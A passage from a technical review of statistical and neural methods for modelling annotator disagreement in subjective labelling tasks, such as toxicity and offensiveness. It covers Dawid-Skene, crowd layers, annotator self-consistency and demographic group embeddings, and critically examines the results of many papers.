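| 2 | A | 0.65 | 0.30 |
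| 3 | B | 0.10 | 0.80 |

For A, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For B, it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability of B is therefore 89%, although two of the three annotators chose A. B is more likely because A is rare and annotator 3, who chose B, seldom misses A.

The formula handles spammers well. If an annotator's answers don't depend on the true label, their factor is the same for both labels and cancels out. The formula also makes use of people who are consistently wrong. If an annotator calls 20% of truly offensive texts offensive and 80% of harmless ones, each time they answer "offensive", the odds that the text is offensive are divided by four. This is sensible for a doctor who has swapped two codes, but on a question of taste it treats the answers of someone with opposite values as evidence for the view they reject.

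Annotators who are outvoted often face a milder version of this problem. The model estimates that they make many errors and gives their labels less weight, which moves the inferred truth further from their view. A coordinated group can pull the inferred truth toward its view, because the formula treats its labels as independent evidence. If one label doubles the odds of "offensive", ten copies multiply the odds by 1,024.

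### The crowd layer

Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, built the same assumption into a neural network. The network computes σ(*x*), the probabilities of the true label for item *x*. A "crowd layer" then multiplies σ by a small matrix *W*ₐ for each annotator:

p(*y* | *x*, *a*) = softmax(*W*ₐσ(*x*)).

Training compares this prediction with the annotator's label and adjusts the matrix and the network together. Each matrix starts as the identity and gradually comes to reflect its annotator's habits, such as labelling many cats as dogs. After training, the developer removes the crowd layer and uses σ as the classifier.

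With the layer still attached, the network models individual annotators' labels, but only in a limited way, because on a yes-or-no question σ contains only one free number, the probability of "yes". The matrix can make an annotator's predicted labels stricter or more lenient than others', or reverse them, which AART can't do. But if σ is the same for a joke about nationalities and a joke about Covid, the model has to predict that each annotator will give both the same label.

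Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu proved in *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* (2023) that this kind of training can recover the annotators' confusions and the correct classifier, even from a finite dataset in which annotators skip items. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a 2024 review, adds that the crowd layer doesn't require annotators to err independently, as EM does. But the proof assumes that a correct classifier exists. If people simply hold different opinions, σ is a shared summary from which the matrices can reconstruct everyone's labels, and the training doesn't ensure that this summary is true.

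### One truth for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, relax the assumption by giving each item one true label per group of annotators. Their model treats the labels as the outcome of three steps:

1. Each group *g* has a true label *T* for the item, which may differ from other groups' labels.
2. Each annotator gives their group's label with probability θₐ, a measure of their competence.
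3. Otherwise, the annotator "spams", choosing a label according to personal habits that have nothing to do with the item.

If the Muslim immigrants who annotated a tweet in HS-Brexit all label it hateful and the other annotators all label it not hateful, Dawid and Skene's model has to treat one group as mistaken. NUTMEG can infer a different label for each group, without treating either as wrong.

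Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew every true label. The simulation had 150 annotators, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, models that assume one true label per item got more of the minority's labels wrong, while NUTMEG remained accurate for both groups. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes a single truth. Dataset builders who rely on MACE could therefore mistake competent annotators who disagree with the majority for careless ones.

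NUTMEG needs enough labels from each group. When 30% of annotators belonged to the minority, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy on the minority's labels. When only 10% did, even 15 labels per item gave lower accuracy. This is largely because random assignment leaves some items with no minority annotator, 17% of them in the first case and 21% in the second.

Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on real politeness and offensiveness ratings, with one output layer per demographic group, and compared the predictions with the labels of new annotators. Training on NUTMEG's labels worked better for politeness than training on majority votes, MACE's labels or raw individual labels, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. The model for raw labels had separate output layers rather than annotator embeddings, so the politeness result doesn't show that NUTMEG would beat embeddings.

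Perspectivists would object that NUTMEG still makes the old assumption, only within each group. A woman who disagrees with most women in the dataset counts as a spammer, just as anyone who disagreed with most annotators did in the original model. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary internally and suggest this as a reason for the offensiveness result.

Assuming a true label makes most sense when annotators are looking for a fact or applying a written policy. Passonneau and Carpenter made this assumption to label word senses from crowdsourced answers. Their approach cost less than half as much as using trained annotators and gave a measure of certainty for each label. Without a filter of this kind, a model trained on raw labels learns spammers' habits as well as other annotators' opinions.

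Perspectivists reply that an error rate measured against other people's answers can't separate incompetence from a minority opinion. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* uses "variation" rather than "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. Xu, T.y.s.s and Plank (2026), in *Position*, go further and treat this variation as worth preserving for its own sake. But the perspectivist case assumes that people usually give their best judgement, which researchers can partly test by asking them the same question twice.

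### How often people contradict themselves

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. They then had 16 people label 50 items for each of four tasks, and label them again two weeks later. The table gives the percentage of labels that stayed the same.

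| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 74.4 | 68.3 |
| Sentiment | 69.2 | 63.6 |
| Textual entailment | 72.6 | 58.6 |
| Anaphora (does a word refer to something?) | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| Overall | 74.2 | 66.7 |

People contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which the original annotators disagreed, so the rate for a whole dataset is probably lower. Some of the contradictions may also be real changes of mind.

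They hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to diagnose individual items. If people agree with themselves but not with each other, the item should be subjective. If they agree with neither themselves nor each other, it should be ambiguous or difficult. But when two researchers read the items and classified them, their categories didn't match the agreement rates. Agreement between the two researchers was also low, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task.

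Self-contradiction limits how well any model can predict a person's labels. Suppose someone has a usual answer to each yes-or-no item and departs from it with probability *s*, independently each time. Their two labels differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which has probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). If they contradict themselves 25% of the time, then

2*s*(1 − *s*) = 0.25, so *s* = (1 − √0.5)/2 ≈ 0.146.

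Even a model that always predicted this person's usual answer to each item would get about 15% of their labels wrong.

This is the highest ceiling consistent with 25% self-contradiction, because it assumes that slips are equally likely on every item. If the person instead answers half the items at random and never slips on the rest, they still contradict themselves 25% of the time, but the best possible accuracy is 75%. Systematic errors don't lower the ceiling, so a spammer who always answers "no" has a ceiling of 100%.

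The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much disagreement reflects stable opinion. The offensiveness items came from the MultiDomain Agreement dataset. With a slip rate of 15%, two people with the same usual answer would give different labels 25.6% of the time, and the observed rate was 31.7%. The difference could arise if only about one pair in eight had different usual answers. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on 16 people and 50 tweets, but it suggests that annotator embeddings have much less stable disagreement to learn from on these tweets than the raw rate of disagreement would suggest.

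### Correcting scores for slips

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use slip rates to correct a classifier's scores. They want to know how many people would agree with its decisions, setting aside labels those people wouldn't usually give. The method has four steps:

1. Group the items by how divided the annotators are, and calculate a slip rate *s* for each group from repeated labels.
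2. Remove the expected slips from each item's soft label. On a yes-or-no question, an observed share *p* becomes (*p* − *s*)/(1 − 2*s*), or 0 if that is negative.
3. Draw a new set of individual test labels from the corrected shares.
4. Score the classifier against these labels.

Jigsaw, a dataset of 1.8 million online comments labelled for toxicity, contains about 100,000 repeated labels. For comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a slip rate of 0.176. A 60/40 split then becomes 65/35. (Gordon and colleagues print 54% and 28% for this example, which doesn't follow from their formula but gives nearly the same split once rescaled to 100%.)

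The table shows the results for a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive item above a random negative one.

| Dataset | Score | Against majority labels | Against individual labels | After removing slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (toxicity) | ROC AUC | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| | Precision | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
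| | Recall | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Adult content | Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Word senses | Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Photographs of objects | Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Nearly all of the drop on the subjective tasks comes from scoring against individuals, and removing slips restores only part of it. A real toxicity classifier's ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726, and its recall fell from 0.83 to 0.50. Gordon and colleagues describe the imaginary classifier's scores as the best any classifier could achieve, which is true of accuracy for classifiers that give everyone the same answer. But ROC AUC depends on ranking, so a model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could score above 0.73.

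The correction was tested on 577 comments that at least one person had labelled three or more times, with each person's most frequent label taken as their usual answer. It brought accuracy 27% closer to its value under those usual answers and ROC AUC 36% closer, so most of the error remained.

The correction can also erase real dissent. If one annotator in ten calls a comment toxic and the slip rate for such comments is above 10%, the corrected share is zero, even if that person firmly holds the view. The risk is greater for datasets without repeated labels, such as the one on credibility. For these, Gordon and colleagues use a model that predicts each label from the answers of similar annotators, as recommender systems do, and count its errors as slips, so an opinion that nobody else shares looks like a slip. On adult content, where they could compare the two methods, this one gave a slip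 rate of 0.226, against 0.054 from repeated labels.

### Asking annotators to judge their own labels

Asking people to label the same items again reveals slips but not systematic errors, which they repeat. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applies the second test, whether people stand by their labels. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They could choose several labels per pair and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 explanations in all. At least a month later, the same four people reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label.

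A label counts as an error if none of the people who chose it upheld their own explanation for it. In one pair, the first statement was that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" but rejected their own explanation in the second round, presumably because a low minimum doesn't rule out a high maximum. The label is therefore an error by this definition, although two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation and a vote among them would have kept the label.

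Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew 500 items from a set already known to divide people. Annotators upheld 89% of their own explanations for their labels. Of the 878 distinct labels on the items, 129 turned out to be errors. Removing the rejected explanations raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, and items still had 1.5 labels on average. Errors and defensible differences were therefore both common, at least among these items.

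They also tested whether software could find the errors. Of the 100 labels GPT-4 rated most suspicious, 46 were errors, compared with 47 for a ranking based on the other annotators' judgements and about 15 for a random choice. GPT-4, which is now an old model, could read the explanations.

The second round would help with some of the hard cases above. A reader who missed the irony would see other people's explanations and could withdraw the label. A spammer would have to invent explanations, which other annotators might reject. But the spammer could still escape the formal definition by approving their own explanations. A coordinated group would uphold its labels. People might also abandon a sincere minority view after reading three explanations against it, and this risk matters more for offensiveness than for entailment.

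Explanations may be useful even without a second round. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted the explanations in VariErr and a similar dataset by type of reasoning, and found that annotators who reasoned in the same way usually chose the same label. But collecting explanations takes a lot of time. VariErr's four annotators each spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or about 20 minutes per item between them. The 2025 competition used only the first-round labels, so models scored better for predicting some labels that the annotators later rejected.

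## Models that represent demographic groups

A group embedding is a trainable vector shared by all annotators with a given attribute, such as an age band. It is trained on every member's labels, whereas an annotator embedding is trained on only one person's. In a toxicity dataset that several of the models below use, 17,172 people gave about 31 labels each, so an age band with a tenth of those people would supply more than 50,000 labels.

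Group embeddings can also help a model predict the judgments of people who have never labelled anything, provided the developer knows their attributes. A platform that moderates attacks on a community may want to know how members of that community would judge a post, which the average annotator's answer doesn't show.

People belong to several groups at once, however. Separate vectors for "Black" and "woman" can each be trained on many labels but may miss what is specific to Black women. A vector for every combination would capture that, but each would be trained on very few labels. In a politeness dataset discussed below, 506 annotators have 293 combinations of gender, race, age, occupation and education, an average of 1.7 people per combination, so a group embedding is nearly an annotator embedding. Rare combinations are also a privacy risk, because someone who knows a colleague's age, race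 and occupation could find that person's labels without a name.

Developers can group annotators by how they label instead of by demographics, which requires no personal information. But these groups don't show whether any particular community is represented, and developers can't assign a new person to one until that person has labelled something.

### Whether a group agrees with itself

A group embedding is useful only if the group's members label alike. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, propose a test for this. In-group cohesion measures how well members agree with each other, for instance by Krippendorff's alpha. Cross-group cohesion is the equivalent measure for pairs of one member and one outsider. The group association index divides the first by the second:

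index = in-group cohesion / cross-group cohesion.

A value of 1 means that group membership makes no difference to agreement. The division matters because on an easy task members would agree closely with everyone, not just with each other. To test significance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators many times, leaving the labels in place, and count how often a shuffled group has a more extreme value than the real one.

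They first applied the test to DICES, the chatbot safety data, after removing 19 unreliable annotators. No age or gender group stood out, and among racial groups only Latine annotators had a significant index (1.14). Combining race and gender revealed larger differences. White men had an index of 0.218/0.173 = 1.26, white women 0.75 and Asian women 0.54. White women therefore agreed more with people outside their group than with one another, as did Asian women. One vector for all white annotators would average two groups that behave differently. But the data included only nine white men and nine Asian women, and after correction for the number of tests, only the white men's index remained significant.

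Geography mattered more in D3, a set of 4,554 social media posts that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. Six of the eight world regions had an index significantly above 1, and sub-Saharan Africa had the highest, 1.36. The 41 people who gave a gender other than man or woman had a much higher index, 2.17. But each annotator rated one batch of about 35 posts, so only about six pairs of these 41 would have rated the same posts if they were spread over the batches at random. Prabhakaran and colleagues use the highest index among an attribute's groups to decide which attributes matter for recruiting annotators. This favours attributes with many small groups, since one of them is likely to score high by chance.

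Even real group differences tend to be small. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of annotators in DICES, D3 and a third dataset. Overall, pairs agreed 63% to 71% of the time, and sharing a demographic group raised agreement by at most 3.1 percentage points. No single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels within items.

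### A selector and its experts

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built DEM-MoE, in which different parts of the network can specialise in different groups. It predicts a rating in four steps:

1. The text encoder ModernBERT produces a vector for the text. The model joins this to vectors for the annotator and for the annotator's attributes, which gives one long vector *x*.
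2. A selector computes a score for each expert, *s* = *Wx* + *b*, and turns the scores into weights *p*. An expert is a small subnetwork.
3. The model keeps the two or three experts with the highest weights and combines their outputs: *h* = Σ *p*ⱼ*f*ⱼ(*x*).
4. An output layer turns *h* into a rating.

There are as many experts as demographic groups, but no expert is tied to a group in advance. Extra penalties in training stop the selector from sending everything to the same few experts and push the experts to differ from one another.

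Xu and colleagues compared their model's average absolute error with that of five other models, including Deng's embeddings, a text-only ModernBERT and a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on annotators' demographic descriptions.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Result for DEM-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 107,620 | 17,172 | Best on every attribute |
| Offensiveness of comments | 1,500 | 262 | Best on every attribute except race |
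| Doctors' communication with patients | 2,230 | 589 | Best on every attribute except gender, where it tied |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | Tied for best on gender and education |
| Safety of chatbot replies (DICES) | 350 | 123 | Behind the fine-tuned Llama |

The most informative comparison is with jury learning, an earlier model that takes the same three inputs as DEM-MoE but has no expert subnetworks. It was often second best but did much worse on toxicity. Only about 40% of the annotators in the toxicity dataset overlap between training and test data, compared with 85% to 92% in the other datasets, so predictions there depend more on the group vectors. DEM-MoE's success on toxicity fits the idea that pooling helps with annotators the model hasn't seen, though the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

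Xu and colleagues think that DEM-MoE needs enough labels for each combination of attributes, and cite 213 labels per combination on toxicity and 44 on politeness. The 44 seems to come from a table that swaps two datasets' label totals, and should be about 85. They also report a correlation of 0.40 between a group's error and its number of labels. Taken literally, this means that groups with more labels had more error, which is the opposite of their conclusion.

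Xu and colleagues acknowledge that intersecting identities are a weak point of their model. The selector scores each expert by adding separate contributions from attributes such as "Black" and "woman", with none from the combination. The experts could still learn the combination, but nothing in the design makes them do so. On the politeness data, one expert specialised in both women and people who had not finished high school. Xu and colleagues warn that such a model may reduce people to fixed group traits, and suggest embeddings for combinations of attributes as a remedy.

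### Labels from simulated annotators

To fill gaps in the data, Xu and colleagues asked four language models to rate items as a person with a given demographic profile would. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, is now an old model. The table compares its average error with the error from always guessing the dataset's mean rating.

| Dataset | Llama 3.3 70B | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.49 | 0.83 |
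| Toxicity | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| Offensiveness | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Politeness | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Doctors' communication | 1.02 | 0.87 |

Xu and colleagues describe Llama's alignment with human ratings as "moderate", which is generous because Llama did worse than the mean on two of the five datasets. Mixing simulated labels into DEM-MoE's training data still helped on offensiveness and safety. It helped little on politeness and not at all on doctors' communication, perhaps because ratings of doctors' communication depend on people's own experience of healthcare. Simulated annotators with randomly chosen profiles helped more than a set chosen to be diverse.

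A language model may supply a stereotype of a group instead of its opinions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend labelling simulated data clearly, using it sparingly on personal subjects and never substituting it for human judgement. One of their training schemes gives simulated labels more weight when they match human ratings, but it also gives extra weight to rare profiles, which have the fewest human ratings to check against.

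### Learning which attributes matter

*McMaster at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) reports that combining several attributes improved predictions on the competition's four tasks, but that a single attribute sometimes worked best. In *Learning Who Disagrees*, Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026) present DiADEM, a model that learns a weight α for each attribute. It uses a separate projection to convert each attribute into a vector, then combines annotator and text by both joining their vectors and multiplying them element by element, as HuBi-Medium does. Training penalises wrong labels, as usual, but also errors in predicting how much annotators' labels vary on each item.

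Shetty and colleagues tested DiADEM on DICES and on VOICED, which covers offence in political texts. It substantially outperformed other neural models and prompted language models, which failed to recover the structure of disagreement even when they reasoned step by step. On DICES, its predicted disagreement correlated with the real disagreement at 0.75. Part of its advantage over the prompted models is to be expected, because only DiADEM was trained to match the variation among annotators.

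Race and age had the largest weights on both datasets. Other analyses of DICES give stronger support for race than for age. GRASP found no significant age group there, and in a regression by Xu and colleagues, race had a coefficient of 0.56 and age 0.12. The weights are comparable only if training keeps the projections to a common size, because doubling the numbers in an attribute's projection and halving its α leaves every prediction the same.

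### Vectors computed from a full profile

DEM-MoE has separate vectors for the person and the attributes. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) presents Socio-Contrastive Learning, which computes the annotator's vector from the attributes. The method starts with a list of zeros and ones that records the person's education, politics, age, gender, race and other attributes. Trainable layers turn the list into a vector, which the model joins to the text's vector to predict the label. Training also uses a contrastive term similar to AART's.

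Because the layers process the whole profile together, they can in principle learn effects specific to a combination of attributes. But two people with identical profiles always get identical vectors, even if they disagree.

Zhang and Çöltekin tested the method on about 6,200 texts labelled for hate speech and 4,600 labelled for toxicity. The table shows F1 scores (out of 100) for the positive label with three text encoders.

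| Model | Hate speech: Sentence-BERT | BERT | RoBERTa | Toxicity: Sentence-BERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only, majority labels | 41.5 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 48.6 | 59.3 | 61.3 |
| Socio-Contrastive Learning | 72.5 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 64.5 |

The main results use Sentence-BERT, where the lead over the baseline is 31 points on hate speech and 16 on toxicity. With the other encoders, it is about 1 point on hate speech and 3 to 4 on toxicity, and scores varied by 1 to 3 points between runs. The Sentence-BERT baseline is very weak. A classifier that called everything hateful would score about 60 on this test set, and one that called everything toxic about 62. The evidence that demographic information helps is therefore much weaker than the main results suggest. The contrastive term added 4.4 points on hate speech and 1.1 on toxicity.

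To find out which attributes matter, Zhang and Çöltekin counted how many of each annotator's 50 nearest neighbours shared an attribute and divided by the number expected by chance. On hate speech, education ranked first at 2.6 times chance, and gender fifth at 1.6 times. This ranking favours attributes with many categories. Chance gives 50% for gender, so its ratio can't exceed 2, while chance gives 24% for education, so its ratio could reach 4. Measured as a share of the largest possible increase over chance, gender is ahead, with 65% against 51%. Some clustering is also inevitable, because the model computes the annotator vectors from these same attributes.

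On toxicity, the method's F1 was 68.5 for non-binary annotators, higher than for women or men, which suggests that it serves small groups well. Zhang and Çöltekin caution against reading much into this, since the score is based on 86 labels and those texts may have been easy. They recommend having all annotators label a shared set of disputed items so that groups can be compared.

### The annotator's group and the targeted group

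None of these designs represents whom a text is about. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, argue that people who belong to the group under attack may understand the harm better and have more at stake. Their model, SAJ-MTL, has one embedding for the annotator's group *a* and another for the targeted group *t*. It adds both to the text's vector and sums the scores of two output layers:

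*z* = *h* + *W*ₐ*e*ₐ + *W*ₜ*e*ₜ, score = *g*ₐ(*z*) + *g*ₜ(*z*).

With four annotator groups and four targeted groups, a model with one output layer per group needs 8 layers, compared with 16 if every pair had its own. Some pairs account for only about 1% of the labels, too few to train a layer. If the output layers are linear, with weights *w*ₐ and *w*ₜ, the score contains the term *w*ₐ·*W*ₜ*e*ₜ, which depends on the pair, so the model can learn that Black annotators are stricter about posts that target Black people. But this term only shifts the score, and the weights on the text itself are *w*ₐ + *w*ₜ, with no part specific to the pair.

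After training, a platform can choose how much weight to give each annotator group for each target. Gupta and colleagues gave all the weight to the targeted group. Their model's macro F1 on a hate speech dataset was 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a model with the annotator's group written into the text and 0.49 for one given only the target. When software predicted the target, the scores were 0.59, 0.49 and 0.45. Recall differed by 0.17 between the best-served and worst-served groups, compared with 0.23 and 0.29 for the other two models.

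Gupta and colleagues present SAJ-MTL as better for privacy because it needs only each annotator's group membership, not an individual survey. This is less data than a full profile, but it still requires collecting race, which is sensitive. To avoid treating groups as uniform, the researchers also trained on every member's label instead of one majority label per group. This raised macro F1 only from 0.64 to 0.65, which is within the variation between runs. The model can learn from the extra labels how divided a group is, but not which members dissent, because all members have the same embedding.

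Even this design needs enough labels from each group. Gupta and colleagues left out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander annotators because there were too few labels from them, so the model can't represent how those communities judge posts that target them.

### Groups found in the labels

The agreement-based clustering of Belay and colleagues needs only anonymous annotator IDs, which avoids most of the privacy problem. It has four steps:

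1. For each pair of annotators, compute Cohen's kappa over the items both labelled. (For tasks with several labels per item, the method uses the overlap between the two sets of labels.)
2. Treat 1 minus this agreement as a distance, and sort the annotators into clusters so that people who agree end up together.
3. Take a majority vote within each cluster, so that each item has one label per cluster.
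4. Train a model on these labels as if each cluster were one annotator.

The number of clusters equals the smallest number of annotators who labeled any item, usually three. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one of the 11 annotators gave 7,982 labels and another only 676. Clustering produced two groups of three people, with 9,736 and 1,266 training labels, and one group of five, with 8,208. This helps the least active annotators, but one cluster still has far fewer labels than the others.

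Belay and colleagues used 40 sentiment, emotion and hate speech datasets in 18 languages, most of them African, including Amharic, Hausa and Yorùbá. In most datasets the same few people labelled everything, so each person counted as a cluster. Only 15 datasets allowed a comparison between clusters and individuals, and the table averages macro F1 over these.

| Design | One output per annotator | One output per cluster | Datasets where clusters did better |
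|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 51.8 | 61.4 | 11 |
| One output layer with several outputs | 54.9 | 65.0 | 11 |
| Separate output layers, shared encoder | 57.2 | 64.1 | 11 |

Models with a separate output layer for each cluster of annotators beat a model trained on majority votes, which averaged 52.7, on all 15 datasets. But some of the losing models had barely learned anything. In the Mozambican Portuguese sentiment data, 66% of labels are "neutral", so always answering "neutral" gives a macro F1 of 26.5, exactly the majority-vote model's score. On Nigerian Pidgin sentiment and English hate speech, that model also scored within half a point of always giving the same answer. Without the Portuguese, Pidgin and Moroccan Arabic sentiment data, the cluster models' lead over models with a separate output layer for each annotator falls from 6.9 points to about 1.5.

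All these scores measure how well the combined predictions match the majority label. They show that clustering can help predict the consensus, but not that it predicts the views of a dissenting cluster. The method also requires annotators to have labelled some of the same items. Most pairs of annotators in MultiDomain Agreement have no items in common, and Belay and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

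## Whether demographic attributes help predict one person's label

A model can estimate a community's average opinion well without being any better at predicting one member's answer. Researchers disagree about whether demographic attributes help with individual predictions, and have sometimes reached opposite conclusions on the same dataset.

### Group averages and individual members

Suppose 55% of people under thirty and 45% of people over fifty would call a comment toxic, and the two groups are equally large. A survey of a few thousand people would easily detect the difference. But if we guess "toxic" for every younger person and "not toxic" for every older one, we are right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% if we ignore age. If the shares were 45% and 35%, the best guess would be "not toxic" for everyone, and knowing people's ages wouldn't change any prediction.

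The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring a person's behaviour from the average of their group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to annotators in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. They note that white annotators may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but that this doesn't make it true of every white annotator.

In the example, two people from the same age group agree about the comment 50.5% of the time, and two people from different groups 49.5%. The largest such gap Wang and colleagues found in real data was 3.1 points, which would correspond to shares of about 59% and 41% in this example. Even then, a guess based on age would be wrong for 41% of people.

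### Three comparisons

Researchers who report that demographics help, or don't, may have compared any of these:

- **Attributes against text alone**, p(*y* | *x*, *g*) against p(*y* | *x*). This tests whether attributes carry any information about the label.
- **Attributes against identity**, p(*y* | *x*, *g*) against p(*y* | *x*, *a*). This tests whether it is more useful to know someone's group or to have their earlier labels.
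- **Attributes added to identity**, p(*y* | *x*, *a*, *g*) against p(*y* | *x*, *a*). This tests whether the group reveals anything that the person's own labels don't.

Groups can differ on average even when group membership does little to help predict one person's labels. Suppose younger people call 55% of comments toxic on average and older people 45%, and individual rates vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 20 points. If we know nothing about a person, our best estimate of their rate is typically off by 20.6 points. Knowing their age reduces this error to 20.0. Knowing one of their labels on a random comment instead reduces it to 18.8, and knowing 20 labels reduces it to 9.1. Adding their age to the 20 labels barely changes the error, which still rounds to 9.1.

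### Real and shuffled groups

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether adding demographic attributes helps a model that already uses each annotator's identity. They used 111,780 labels from the large toxicity dataset on which DEM-MoE did well, given by 5,002 people who had labelled about 22 comments each. The baseline was RoBERTa with a separate output layer for each annotator. In the demographic version, the text's vector *h* first passes through a layer shared by everyone in the annotator's group, then through the annotator's own output layer. The researchers built separate models for gender, age, education and sexual orientation.

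Each group layer adds about 590,000 parameters, so a better score could come from the model's larger size rather than from the demographic information. The control was the same model trained with annotators shuffled among the groups, keeping the groups' relative sizes. The table shows macro F1 (out of 100) for some of the groups, on new comments labeled by annotators seen in training.

| Group | Annotators | No group layer | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
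|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2,450 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Men | 2,116 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Aged 18–24 | 489 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 65 or older | 119 | 63.3 | 64.7 | 62.8 |
| Some college, no degree | 861 | 58.7 | 59.4 | 60.0 |
| Did not finish high school | 25 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 60.2 |

Shuffled groups did as well as real ones and had the highest average for most demographic groups. The 3.8-point gain for people who did not finish high school comes from 25 annotators, whose scores varied by nearly 5 points. After correction for repeated testing, no real group differed significantly from either alternative in more than 2 of the 12 test rounds.

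However, the design gave demographics little chance to help. The group layer is linear. If it multiplies *h* by a matrix *G*, the annotator's score is *w*ₐ·(*Gh*) = (*G*ᵀ*w*ₐ)·*h*, a weighted sum of *h* that the annotator's own layer could already compute. The group layer can therefore help only by pooling members' labels during training. But its output reaches the prediction through *w*ₐ, which has 768 weights per label and only about 17 training labels to adjust them. Zhang and Çöltekin also attribute the null result to the shortage of labels for each annotator's layer.

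Orlikowski's group raises another limitation, which is that single attributes may be too coarse, because being a man may mean something different depending on one's education. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of model gains nothing from using one attribute at a time, but weaker evidence that attributes contain no useful information.

### Attributes as a hidden ID

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) avoided both limitations and ran all three comparisons. They combined five existing datasets, for a total of 21,632 texts, 2,614 annotators and 147,297 labels. The annotators had rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. Annotators gave 40 to 50 labels each on average, except in the safety data, where everyone rated all 350 conversations.

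The researchers fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3 8B with one output layer shared by all annotators. Before each text, the input included a short line with the annotator's demographics (race, age, gender and education), ID number, or both. A baseline version received only the text. They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds to detect small differences.

For annotators seen in training, adding attributes to the text improved macro F1 on all five tasks. Adding IDs improved it much more, and adding attributes on top of IDs made no substantial difference. For unseen annotators, neither attributes nor IDs helped appreciably. This is expected for IDs, which are new to the model, but if the model had learned how, say, older women with a college degree tend to rate politeness, it should have been able to apply that to a new annotator in that group.

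Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators with unique and common combinations of attributes to find out why attributes helped only with familiar people. In the intimacy data, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with no education beyond high school. Attributes substantially improved predictions for people with unique combinations, but not consistently for people with the most common ones. The model had apparently learned to recognise individuals by their attributes, as it would by an ID.

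The paper's appendix mentions another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles have had more distinctive experiences, which shape their labels more strongly. These datasets can't rule that out, because when only one annotator has a given combination of attributes, nobody can separate what is typical of the combination from what is typical of that person.

The researchers also checked where knowing the annotator matters most. They divided the texts into a more and a less contested half and measured the Wasserstein distance between predicted and actual ratings. On the less contested half, information about the annotators made little difference, which makes sense because predicting the same rating for everyone causes little error when people agree. On the more contested half, attributes reduced the distance and IDs reduced it most. With IDs, the model predicted ratings of the more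 contested texts almost as well as those of the less contested ones, except on offensiveness.

A smaller test with Mistral 7B, another language model, showed the same pattern for seen annotators on intimacy and offensiveness. But all the annotators were in the US, and the sentiment data included only people over 50, so the results provide little evidence about differences between countries, or between young and old on sentiment.

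### An experiment in which attributes beat IDs

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used the same toxicity dataset as the 2023 study with shuffled groups, but predicted ratings from 0 to 4 rather than yes-or-no labels. They described each annotator in ordinary sentences placed before the comment, giving the person's age band, race, gender, education, politics, religion, parenthood, sexual orientation and gender identity. They also included survey answers about the person's life online, such as which kinds of site they used, whether anyone had targeted them with toxic comments, and whether they considered such comments a problem.

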